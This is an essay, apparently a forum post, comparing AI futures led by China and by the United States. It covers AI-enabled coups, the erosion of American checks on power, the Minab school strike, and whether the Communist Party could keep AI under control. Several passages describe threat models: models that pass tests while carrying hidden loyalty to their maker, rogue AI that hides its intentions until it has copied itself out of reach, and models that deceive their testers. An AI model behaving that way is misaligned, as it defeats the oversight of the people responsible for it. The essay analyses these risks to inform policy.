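Wei Dai's preference for a future under the CCP and Joseph Chu's hopes for Chinese communism both appeared in replies to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay's author tries to imagine the worst case, in which superintelligence gives the Party control of the whole future, and expects most people in that future to live fairly well.

The author's reasons are mostly about what superintelligence would change. Central planning has been less innovative than markets, but a superintelligent planner might compete with them and would probably avoid disasters like the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward. Rulers who knew nobody could overthrow them might let people say what they liked. Minorities might still suffer, but the author thinks they would be a tiny share of trillions of future people, because the state would have assimilated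 them or left them out of the settlement of space.

The argument about minorities shows the limits of judging a future by its average welfare. On that measure, a future without Uyghur or Tibetan culture is no worse than one with both, provided people are just as happy. The author admits that the future looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

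Current surveys give modest support to the idea that people would be reasonably content. Another commenter pointed out that China scores 5.9 out of 10 in the World Happiness Report, ranking 68th of 147 countries and ahead of some democracies, including Indonesia. But China's government still needs its people's work and has some reason to fear their anger. The author worries that the state might take less care of its people once it no longer needed them.

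The author nevertheless thinks such a future would lose most of its possible value, because moral progress would stop. Over the last few centuries, people have come to care more about the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. The best futures may depend on further moral progress, perhaps including concern for digital minds, and a free society with many competing views is more likely to achieve it. If the Party controlled everything, people could live comfortably forever but be unable to improve the values they lived under.

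Under this argument, the value gap could be very large or fairly small, depending on how good a US-led future would be. If a Chinese-led future achieved 10% of what was possible and a US-led one achieved 50%, the value gap would be 80%. If moral progress also stopped under American leadership, and that future achieved only 12%, the gap would be about 17%. The author is fairly confident that a US-led future would be better, but very unsure how much better.

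The evidence that moral progress comes mainly from the West is also thin. When a reader asked for a source for the claim that Western moral philosophy was stronger, the author said it was based on impressions. The essay notes that women in the Soviet Union took paid jobs earlier than women in the West. Chu mentioned Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences for everyone more than 2,000 years before utilitarianism.

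A more important objection is that if one person or a small group holds all the power, the outcome depends mostly on how they decide what to do and whether they want to become wiser. The West made its moral progress through arguments among millions of people, many of whom had to fight their own governments. We can learn little from that history about what any single ruler, Chinese or American, would do.

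### Would a secure regime repress less?

The hope that a secure Party would allow more freedom assumes that repression comes mainly from fear, as does Scott Alexander's remark about the Uyghur camps. *AI-tocracy* offers some support for this assumption. Local police bought facial recognition after unrest and not much before it, so they might buy less if there were no unrest.

History is less encouraging. Stalin had already defeated his main rivals when his secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into false confessions and executed them. Mao had ruled for 17 years when he launched the Cultural Revolution. Neither faced a serious popular revolt, but both feared rivals within their own parties. A ruler with perfectly obedient AI might not have that fear.

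Fanaticism can be a motive as well as fear. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to people with fanatical ideologies, although many of the classifications are uncertain.

Communist governments have relaxed their control before, but usually because a new leader wanted to, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, describes how personal freedom grew under Deng and his successors while the Party kept strict control of the media, universities and online speech, and never permitted independent organising. This is roughly the bargain the essay hopes for, but it came after a change of leader and a decade of chaos, and the regime was no more secure than before.

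More recent events in China point the other way. Hong Kong police added facial recognition years after the protests ended. The Ethnic Unity Law reaches into schools and homes, and its stated aim of a common national identity goes well beyond preventing revolt. Party leaders may still feel insecure, and no past regime has been as safe as one with superintelligence might be. But the essay also notes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed control once firmly in power, and its author is "far from confident" that the Party would.

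The prediction would be more plausible if the Party began to tolerate more criticism as AI made its rule more secure, but so far the Party has used AI to watch people more closely.

### A Party that changes, and Taiwan

One commenter complained that the essay treated the Party's present values as permanent, even though its outlook had changed enormously several times in a century and might change again. Under Mao, the Party put ideology above science and closed schools and universities. Deng made science and technology the basis of development, and the Chinese economy grew about a hundredfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s.

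The author replied that superintelligence could be used to lock in the Party's values, in which case another reformer like Deng might never get the chance to change them. The Party can also change for the worse, as it has under Xi, who has moved it back towards tighter control. Its history is therefore a good reason not to assume that a Chinese-led future would be today's China on a larger scale, but a weaker reason to expect improvement.

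Taiwan is the best evidence that Chinese culture isn't the problem. It shares much of the mainland's heritage but is a liberal democracy, and it scores 6.7 in the World Happiness Report, though it is also much richer than China. Welzel's survey study is also evidence against blaming Chinese culture, but neither it nor Taiwan's example is an argument for the CCP.

Taiwan also shows that one-party rule can end peacefully. The Nationalist Party kept the island under martial law until 1987, then gradually allowed competitive elections. But the party depended on the United States for protection, so it had good reason to care what Americans thought. A Communist Party that dominated the world would face no such pressure.

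### How many people want eternal punishment

The worst possible future under any dictator would include extreme suffering inflicted on purpose. Its value could be negative, so the value gap could exceed 100%. David Althaus's survey is relevant to this risk. In the figures he gave Wei Dai, consistent support for extreme eternal punishment was about five or six points higher in China than in the United States.

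The survey's report, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, explains what "consistent" means. Respondents were asked whether they would create a hell if none existed, and whether they wanted a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. Consistent respondents agreed with such a statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said in a separate question that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

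The report groups the countries and gives somewhat different figures. On the question about creating hell, the rates were 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion doesn't explain this division, because Britain and China are both mostly non-religious, and Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are all mostly Muslim.

Several problems make the comparison between China and the United States unreliable. The researchers surveyed 3,082 people but kept only 1,084, excluding the rest for failing attention checks, giving inconsistent answers, or other reasons. If each of the six countries supplied about 180 of the 1,084, a difference of five or six points between two countries could easily be due to chance. The respondents weren't a representative sample, translation may have changed the meaning of some questions, and people often answer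 abstract questions carelessly. Many gave inconsistent answers, so the researchers required agreement across several questions.

Even an accurate survey of the public would reveal little about the few people who would make the decision in a world dictatorship. Party leaders might be more or less vengeful than ordinary Chinese citizens. The survey gives some reason to worry about any ruler with unlimited power, but almost no reason to prefer one country over the other.

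## The dangers of a transition led by the United States

The value gap depends on how good both futures are, so it could be small if the American future is worse than people assume. American institutions are the main reason to prefer a US-led transition, but they were built for a world in which exercising power required the cooperation of many people. Advanced AI might let a president, an official or the head of a company exercise power without that cooperation.

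### How a few people could seize power

A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. In December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers were slow to act, and lawmakers got inside and voted the decree down within hours.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), describes how AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. The most direct way is to replace people with AI systems that are loyal to one person. A government would have legitimate reasons to begin, since AI analysts and robot soldiers would be fast and cheap, and rivals might already be using them. If the designers simply copied the chain of command, the machines would obey the president. Human soldiers swear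 an oath to the Constitution and can refuse illegal orders. Unless designers make the machines do the same, each replacement removes a person who could have refused an illegal order. Eventually the president could order the arrest of lawmakers without anyone's agreement.

The head of an AI company doesn't command an army, so he would need to work in secret. He could train a model that behaves lawfully in every test but is loyal to him. That model would help design the next one and pass the loyalty on. Fewer people would need to know about the plan as AI did more of the research. The army and government agencies would install the model's successors because they were the best available, and at the right moment those systems would act for him.

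A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself. If AI were improving very fast, a company or the officials supervising it might have huge numbers of expert AI strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else could match. They could use these to break into military networks or plant hidden loyalties in other people's systems.

An AI-assisted coup would be difficult. Robots are still far from replacing most soldiers, a hidden loyalty in an AI system has to escape detection in outside testing, and exclusive access to the strongest systems doesn't last long when competitors are close behind. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar partly answer this by noting that a plotter needn't control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene. They recommend rules that stop AI from helping anyone seize power, audits for hidden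 loyalties, and wider access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several companies.

According to a comment in the paper's online discussion, a human coup would make it easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust AI to take power for him, at a time when he can't easily use people to keep it in check. If the AI did hand power to the plotter, that would be evidence that alignment was working.

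The value gap covers only futures where humans keep control of AI, and a human coup can succeed only in those futures. Suppose humans kept control in 80% of all US-led futures, and 8% of all US-led futures contained a successful coup. The chance of a successful coup would then be 10% in the futures that the gap covers.

### Checks on the president

The strength of existing limits partly determines how easily someone could misuse AI in government. Recent measurements suggest that these limits have weakened quickly.

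The American score for liberal democracy fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Sweden. This was the largest one-year fall in V-Dem's records for the country, which go back to 1789. V-Dem calculates its indices by combining scores from experts on each country, who rate dozens of features of its political system, usually with at least five experts per question. The 2025 score is uncertain, but even the top of its likely range, 0.51 to 0.62, is far below the 2024 score.

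The largest decline was in the limits that Congress places on the president. That score fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest in over 100 years, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). The score for the limits that courts impose fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. During 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. He also fired the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies, whose job was to look for abuses from inside. The decline was also unusually fast, since a similar one took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India.

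Other indices show a smaller fall. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* reports that the rating from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, dropped from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit's from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. Both fell by less than 4%, compared with 24% for V-Dem's. The Economist Intelligence Unit also counts political participation and culture, which may explain part of the difference.

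All three organisations rely heavily on expert judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have suggested that experts who constantly hear that democracy is in decline may rate countries lower as a result. They found little sign of a recent global decline in more objective measures. Defenders of the indices reply that those measures also have errors and biases. The criticism is a reason to distrust small changes across many countries, but experts would have to be very pessimistic to produce a one-year fall as large as V-Dem's. The White House called V-Dem "irrelevant" and "blatantly biased", according to The Public's Radio's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed, global report finds*.

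There are also signs of a partial recovery. In July 2026, Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys political scientists in the United States, asked 568 of them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 60, up from a low of 53 in April 2025 but below the 67 of November 2024 (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026). About 55% thought the country had free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, while 41% thought its elections were unfair and its checks weak.

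For 2032, these experts gave, on average, a 27% chance of unfair elections and weak checks, and an 8% chance that nobody could vote the country's leaders out. Bright Line Watch notes that its experts have tended to be too pessimistic about specific threats to democracy. But the survey covered politics in general, and advanced AI could make the worst case more likely than the experts expected.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that American laws don't anticipate what AI can do, such as identifying people from anonymous data or making high-stakes decisions about millions of people. Congress and the courts have also been much slower to adopt AI than the executive branch, so they may be too slow to check a president whose staff use it. He imagines a government using a data centre full of AI tax inspectors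 against its opponents. Unlike human inspectors, they wouldn't leak, resign or report wrongdoing.

### Companies, and who sets the limits

An AI company could gain a lot of power without a coup, because it decides who can use its strongest models and what those models will refuse to do, and nobody elected its leaders. Its owners could also become very rich while AI replaced most workers, though Barak expects voters to make the government deal with that as long as the country stays democratic.

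Governments and companies are already arguing over who sets the limits on how AI is used. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

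Both sides had a point. If a supplier can veto what the army does, an unelected executive has power over national defence. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit when, as Barak says, the law hasn't caught up with the technology. Anthropic's refusal set a limit on surveillance that Congress hadn't set, though the government can get around it by buying from a more willing competitor.

Barak doubts that companies can prevent abuse by giving their models good characters. A model working on classified files knows little about the outside world and may not be able to tell whether it is helping with a power grab. Armies will also want systems that follow predictable rules, which will pressure companies to supply models that refuse less. Nor would he want an AI that leaked secrets on its own judgement. He would rather give strong AI to the press, the public and the bodies that oversee the government.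 An AI monitor could read far more documents than a human inspector, and a government might let it see more secrets because its memory can be erased.

Barak's disagreement with *AI-Enabled Coups* is smaller than it looks. A rule against helping with coups could be simple and predictable, and the paper also recommends outside checks. But Barak is right that refusals can't be the only protection, since whoever controls a model's training can remove them.

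### The strike on the school in Minab

The war with Iran offers some evidence of how American forces behave when they have powerful AI. On the first day of the war, February 28, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

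The military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that Maven recommended the site as a target. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff trusted it too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

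Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision.

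Even if both companies are right, that isn't very reassuring. A person who approves a strike may have only minutes to question a list that a machine prepared. If Amodei didn't know how the military had used Claude, his company would struggle to enforce any limits on that use.

The strike shows that the United States put AI to use in war faster than it strengthened the human checks around it, and in this case it had weakened one of those checks. How much of the blame belongs to AI is hard to say, because outdated intelligence caused such mistakes long before AI was involved, as when American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The strike also doesn't show that China would be more careful, because China hasn't fought a major war since 1979.

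The Pentagon's response is also evidence about accountability. An investigation began in March (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), and by July members of Congress were calling for the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, officials were planning to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by November 26, after the November 3 elections (Newsweek, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

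Still, the public knows roughly what went wrong. People inside the review talked to reporters, who published what they said, and members of Congress demanded answers. A Chinese journalist who reported the same things about the Chinese army would probably go to prison. But the American public found out because human staff were willing to talk, and AI might replace those staff.

### How Americans correct mistakes

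People who favour an American lead can accept most of this and still argue that a democracy doesn't always need good leaders, because it has ways to find and reverse its mistakes.

The midterms are the best recent evidence for this. V-Dem scores elections only in the years when they happen, so its low figure for 2025 contained no new information about elections. Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem had called the 2026 vote "a critical test". Democrats won both the House and the Senate (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*, 2026). From January, Trump's opponents will control a Congress that had largely stopped overseeing him, and they can hold hearings on Minab and demand documents. Trump also has only two years left in office.

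Other countries have also recovered. V-Dem's report counts ten that are now reversing an earlier decline, including Brazil and Poland, which both began to recover before their democracies broke down. But recovery can be slow. Polish voters removed the Law and Justice party in 2023 after eight years in power, and by 2025 Poland's score was still below its 2015 level.

Courts have kept some of their power too. The Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs in early 2026. He called the justices "fools" and imposed a new tariff under a different law, which evaded the ruling without openly defying it. The same court has also made the president stronger, for example by ending the legal protection of the leaders of independent agencies.

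Federalism helps because the states run elections, so a president can't take over the count by giving orders to one office. Before the midterms, 82% of Bright Line Watch's experts were confident that votes across the country would be counted as voters intended. States can also misuse their power over elections, and only 4% of the experts thought that electoral districts were drawn without favouring a party.

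Competition between AI companies offers similar protection. If the government, the courts and the opposition can all use models from several developers, hidden loyalties in one company's models can't spread everywhere, and a rival's model may detect them. China also has many strong AI companies, but they all answer to the Communist Party.

The argument's weakness is that American institutions may not have time to respond. Trump took office in January 2025, and voters had to wait 21 months for a national election. That was soon enough to respond to ordinary abuses of power, but if AI gave its owner an overwhelming advantage within a few months, the next election might come too late. A slower transition would give American institutions more chances to work, which is a reason for restraint even for someone who cares only about keeping China from ruling the world.

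### How much the value gap narrows

Suppose a US-led future with working democracy is worth 1, and a China-led future is worth 0.5. If American democracy were certain to survive, the value gap would be 50%. The table shows how the gap changes with the chance of a permanent American dictatorship, assuming humans keep control of AI. The middle column assumes such a dictatorship would be as good as a China-led future. The last column assumes it would be half as good, perhaps because one person with no party to answer to would be more dangerous than a group.

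| Chance of a permanent American dictatorship | Value gap if it is as good as a China-led future | Value gap if it is half as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% | 46% |
| 35% | 39% | 32% |
| 67% | 25% | 0% |

The 35% row comes from adding up the experts' two worst cases for 2032 and treating both as permanent. That is probably too pessimistic, since people who rig elections have often lost them anyway, but even under that assumption, most of the value gap remains. The weakening of American democracy is therefore a good reason to lower an estimate of the gap, but not to set it at zero.

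The result is different for someone who expects a China-led future to be fairly mild. An American lead is as bad as a Chinese one when the chance of an American dictatorship, multiplied by the value it would destroy, equals the value that a Chinese lead would destroy. If a Chinese lead would destroy only 10% of the future's value and an American dictatorship would destroy half, the two are equally bad at a 20% chance of dictatorship. Outside the United States, the comparison also depends on how far each country could impose its will, because a dictator in Washington who faced strong rivals would mostly be a disaster for Americans.

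The gap would narrow if a president used AI to get around the courts or an election, if the military adopted AI that obeyed one person without legal limits, or if a single company or government project alone had the strongest models. Publishing the Minab findings and requiring independent audits for hidden loyalties would be evidence in the other direction.

Some plans for beating China would make these dangers worse. A secret national project modeled on the Manhattan Project might widen the American lead, but it would also give a few officials exclusive access to the most powerful AI and leave the president with fewer people to persuade.

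## Whether Chinese leaders would keep AI under control

One fear about a Chinese lead is that Chinese developers would be careless, but some people argue that the Chinese Communist Party's self-interest would make them careful. The Party has spent decades removing rivals, so it should see an AI it can't control as another rival. The intolerance of rivals that makes its rule frightening might therefore lead it to build superintelligence more safely.

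### A party that fears rivals

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, made a version of this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025. He pointed to a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science policy and runs the office of the Party's cybersecurity commission. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China has to invest in AI but can't go all out without knowing what the brakes are. Shih thinks Chinese leaders are very afraid that someone, perhaps even inside the Party, will use AI to take power from it, so being able to stop AI matters to them as much as building it.

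Shih thinks the Party will want every agency and company that uses advanced AI to have someone who can stop it if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such a person or team at its headquarters, because every major Chinese internet company does.

The June 2026 LessWrong essay that expected a Chinese victory to be not much worse builds on this interview. It argues that if AI companies are about to create the equivalent of a country full of geniuses, a regime like the CCP would naturally see this as a threat of invasion. On this view, the more someone distrusts the Party's motives, the more they can trust it to stop a rogue AI. The essay has less confidence in Washington, which is reluctant to interfere with private companies and might act only after a public outcry.

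But Shih mostly describes a fear of people who would use AI against the Party, and an AI that acts on its own is a different danger. A ruler who distrusts his officials might protect himself by giving more of their work to AI, which would leave him more exposed to that second danger. American presidents and chief executives would also lose their power to a rogue superintelligence, so the argument holds only if the Party is more alert to the danger than they are.

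### What Beijing has done so far

The best evidence that some people in the Party fear AI itself is a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. It warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" might pursue aims people never expected, and that humanity might not survive. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan knows of no stronger warning about existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese publication. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it didn't call for slowing down. In May the journal had published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), in which the head of a state research institute cited Xi's view that faster AI development was a strategic question for China. Chinese leaders may well both fear AI and want to develop it faster.

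State media have also published people who want to put safety first. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences explained to a People's Daily commentator why safety should be the top priority. China Daily added that the views weren't necessarily its own. Officials evidently tolerate this opinion, though they may not share it.

Xi's two meetings with Trump in the autumn produced less than either government's statements suggest. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Xi said in Washington in September that AI "must be kept under human control". The summit produced the dialogue and the hotline, but no slowdown. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. On September 26, just after the summit, he rejected both slowing AI development and cooperating on it.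 "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

The two presidents met again on November 19 in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's own account of the meeting is short and adds little. The guardrails are weak evidence of anything until someone publishes them. A country could also keep humans involved in military decisions while building more capable models as fast as possible.

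We can learn more about Beijing's priorities from its actions at home. In December 2025, Trump announced that the United States would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China (Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*). According to the LessWrong post, China has been refusing them in order to develop its own chip industry, although its laboratories are short of computing power. A government that cared only about reaching superintelligence first would probably have taken the chips. But China could have refused them without fearing AI, because depending on an American supplier is risky and a strong domestic chip industry would let it develop AI faster later.

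Chinese courts have also restricted replacing workers with AI. One in Hangzhou held that employers must first offer training, reasonable reassignment and compensation, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). The LessWrong author says such rulings hold back AI companies' revenue, since a business that has to keep its workers will pay less for software to replace them. The rulings slow the use of AI more than they slow research.

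In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) thinks Beijing takes many AI risks more seriously than Washington does. His examples are job losses, malicious use, cyberattacks, and threats to political and social stability, none of which involves an AI with goals of its own. They all fit Shih's account of a party that will restrain a technology to protect its own position.

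### Three things called control

When Chinese officials promise to keep AI under control, they could mean that models output only what the Party allows, that companies obey the state, or that an AI's goals are the ones its makers intended. China is strong on the first two, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee the third for a superintelligence.

When asked what would make DeepSeek's staff shut down an AI, Shih imagined one producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could deal with it. A model with dangerous goals might never mention Falun Gong. It could also pass the national standard's tests by refusing 95% of the forbidden questions. The LessWrong post cites an audit of DeepSeek's model. Politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's internal reasoning, but the model omitted or rephrased it in the answer, so training had changed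 what the model told users without removing the underlying information.

Some people worry that this kind of training could teach models to deceive in general. The LessWrong post looked for evidence of this and found none. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%, while two OpenAI models scored about 47% and 59%. However, those weren't OpenAI's best models, and the comparison measured how often models lie, not how well they could lie if they had a reason to.

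The state's power over companies is more useful. Since 2022, China has built up rules that include filing, assessment, technical standards and government oversight (Carr, *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, 2026). The state also invests in the companies it regulates. In May, its semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a financing round for DeepSeek, ETO reports. If an AI went rogue, Beijing could respond by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting the people responsible, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). It could probably do this faster than Washington. But arresting people wouldn't stop software that had already copied itself to another country.

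Control over an AI's goals is a technical problem, and Chinese writers don't always separate it from the other two. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" in AI. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of whatever they mean by control. The term could therefore cover both a failure of censorship and a superintelligence disabling its own off switch.

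A government can want to control an AI's goals without knowing how to. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) find in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that people who expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world and people who expect it to cause extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether its operators could keep control of it. A frightened government can pay for research and give researchers more time, but the research may still fail.

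The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 shows that people who badly want control, and have a safety mechanism meant to provide it, may still fail if they don't properly understand the mechanism. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, control rods began to enter the reactor core. The rods had graphite sections that briefly increased the power at the bottom of the core, which helped cause the explosion.

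Staff who can shut down an AI system might stop a clumsy one that misbehaves openly. They would be less useful against one that hid its intentions until it had copies elsewhere. The LessWrong author concedes that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable rogue AI. The brakes Shih describes are therefore most valuable early on, when a minor accident could still serve as a warning.

### How careful Chinese companies are

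The companies that build the models would have to do most of the technical work of keeping AI under control, and American companies publish more about how they do it. Anthropic has complained that few Chinese laboratories publish safety tests. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but the LessWrong author, who is much more sympathetic to China, also thinks they put less time and care into safety.

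Amadori and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies that set red lines for dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. These commitments are voluntary, and companies can withdraw them. Earlier in 2026, according to the LessWrong post, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

Chinese companies face more government rules, though many of these concern content and misuse. Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for some of the same dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing released an updated framework on AI risks in September 2026 while rejecting an American-led slowdown. A framework helps only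 if companies run difficult tests and act on the results, and Chinese companies publish so little that it is hard for outsiders to check whether they do.

Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories expect to rely on American work on alignment and security. This is a sensible way for a follower to save money. But in a China-led transition, Chinese companies would reach the most dangerous systems first and have nobody to copy. Their current practices are therefore a worse guide to the risk of a Chinese lead than to the risk of a Chinese company in second place, unless the companies start doing this research themselves as they catch up.

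Open-weight models also weaken Shih's account. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announces a model called GLM 6 and releases its weights online hours later, as it has done with other models. Within days, security experts find that it can discover unknown software flaws as well as Anthropic's Mythos can, and they scramble to warn officials in both countries. By then, anyone might have a copy, and no official in Beijing could switch them all off. Chinese developers defend open weights partly because security teams can inspect the models and use them to protect systems. That is a real benefit, but a government determined to be able to stop every powerful model would have good reason to restrict such releases.

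Chinese companies also talk openly about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. Chinese researchers have written papers about "L5" AI, which could manage its own improvement without human intervention. American companies are doing the same and are further ahead, so this doesn't make Chinese developers unusually reckless. But it suggests that the Party hasn't yet decided that self-improving AI is a threat to its rule.

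### Whether bad news would reach Beijing

The power to stop an AI system is useless if nobody tells the leaders who hold it that something is wrong. Soviet specialists saw the problem with Chernobyl's type of control rods at another reactor in 1983, but nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl before the accident.

China's response to COVID-19 had a similar failure at the start. In early January 2020, local police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. Three weeks later, the country's leadership decided to act and sealed off the city of 11 million people, a response on a scale few other governments could have managed. If an AI were improving itself quickly, a three-week delay might be too long.

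The LessWrong author worries that officials inside AI companies would behave like those in Wuhan. Under pressure to win, an official who noticed a problem might ignore it or accept a superficial fix to avoid being seen as a troublemaker. An employee who told the public would probably be punished, so employees would have to report problems to the Party instead. This would work only if the person who received the report understood the problem and wanted to hear about it.

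Shih is more hopeful, and thinks Xi is probably better prepared for AI than American leaders are, because Chinese experts talk to the top leadership all the time. But a professor risks little by explaining a future danger to the Politburo, while an engineer who reports that the country's best model has been deceiving its testers may be accusing powerful people of negligence. Shih also says that some senior officials may have risen because they weren't very capable and depended on Xi, which wouldn't encourage them to bring him bad news.

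American companies and officials hide bad news too, and the Pentagon withheld its findings on Minab. But American employees can take their concerns to reporters, courts or members of Congress, with some legal protection. China would need very effective private channels to make up for the lack of public ones.

### A safer lead and a longer dictatorship

If Shih is right and the CCP manages to make its AI safer, a Chinese lead would be less likely to end in a loss of control, but the CCP would also be more likely to stay in charge of the AI it had built.

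In an earlier illustration, the chance of losing control of AI was 10% under an American lead and 25% under a Chinese one. With a value gap of 30%, the harm of a Chinese lead was 37.5 points. If the Party's caution cut the risk under a Chinese lead from 25% to 15%, the harm would fall to 30.5 points. But AI that reliably obeyed the Party would also make permanent rule more feasible. If this raised the value gap to 40%, the harm would be 39 points, slightly more than the original 37.5. A value gap above about 38% would outweigh the benefit of the lower risk.

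The Party already uses AI to watch its own members. The translator David Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, introduces a Chinese essay on how AI can help the Party's anti-corruption and discipline bodies. He comments that automated auditing can favour centralisation, but that the results depend on who controls the data and decides what counts as suspicious. Such a system could catch corrupt officials, but also the secret sceptics whom Caplan considered the main threat to a totalitarian regime. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, calls China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve Party control, and tools like these serve both purposes.

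The same fear could make an agreement easier. If the Party would hold back for its own safety, the United States wouldn't have to rely on its goodwill, and each side would have more reason to expect restraint from the other. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that China will take AI safety seriously if its policymakers see it as a domestic priority, but not if they see it as a foreign demand. He draws on the example of climate change, which he thinks Chinese leaders came to believe in for themselves around the late 2000s. American lectures about AI could therefore be counterproductive, while Chinese scientists such as Zeng might persuade policymakers.

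Even if both governments feared losing control of AI, distrust could still prevent a deal. Analysts told CBS News that the rivalry risked driving humanity "off a cliff" (CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). Not every shared interest would help people in China, since both governments might agree on ways to keep AI obedient to the state.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

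The hope that the Party fears superintelligence doesn't fit very well with another reassuring claim, that the Party isn't trying to build it, because leaders who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to prepare ways to slow or stop it.

The case that China isn't racing rests mainly on what its government has published and funded. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's AI+ plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top planning agency has compared AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet. The state hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require.

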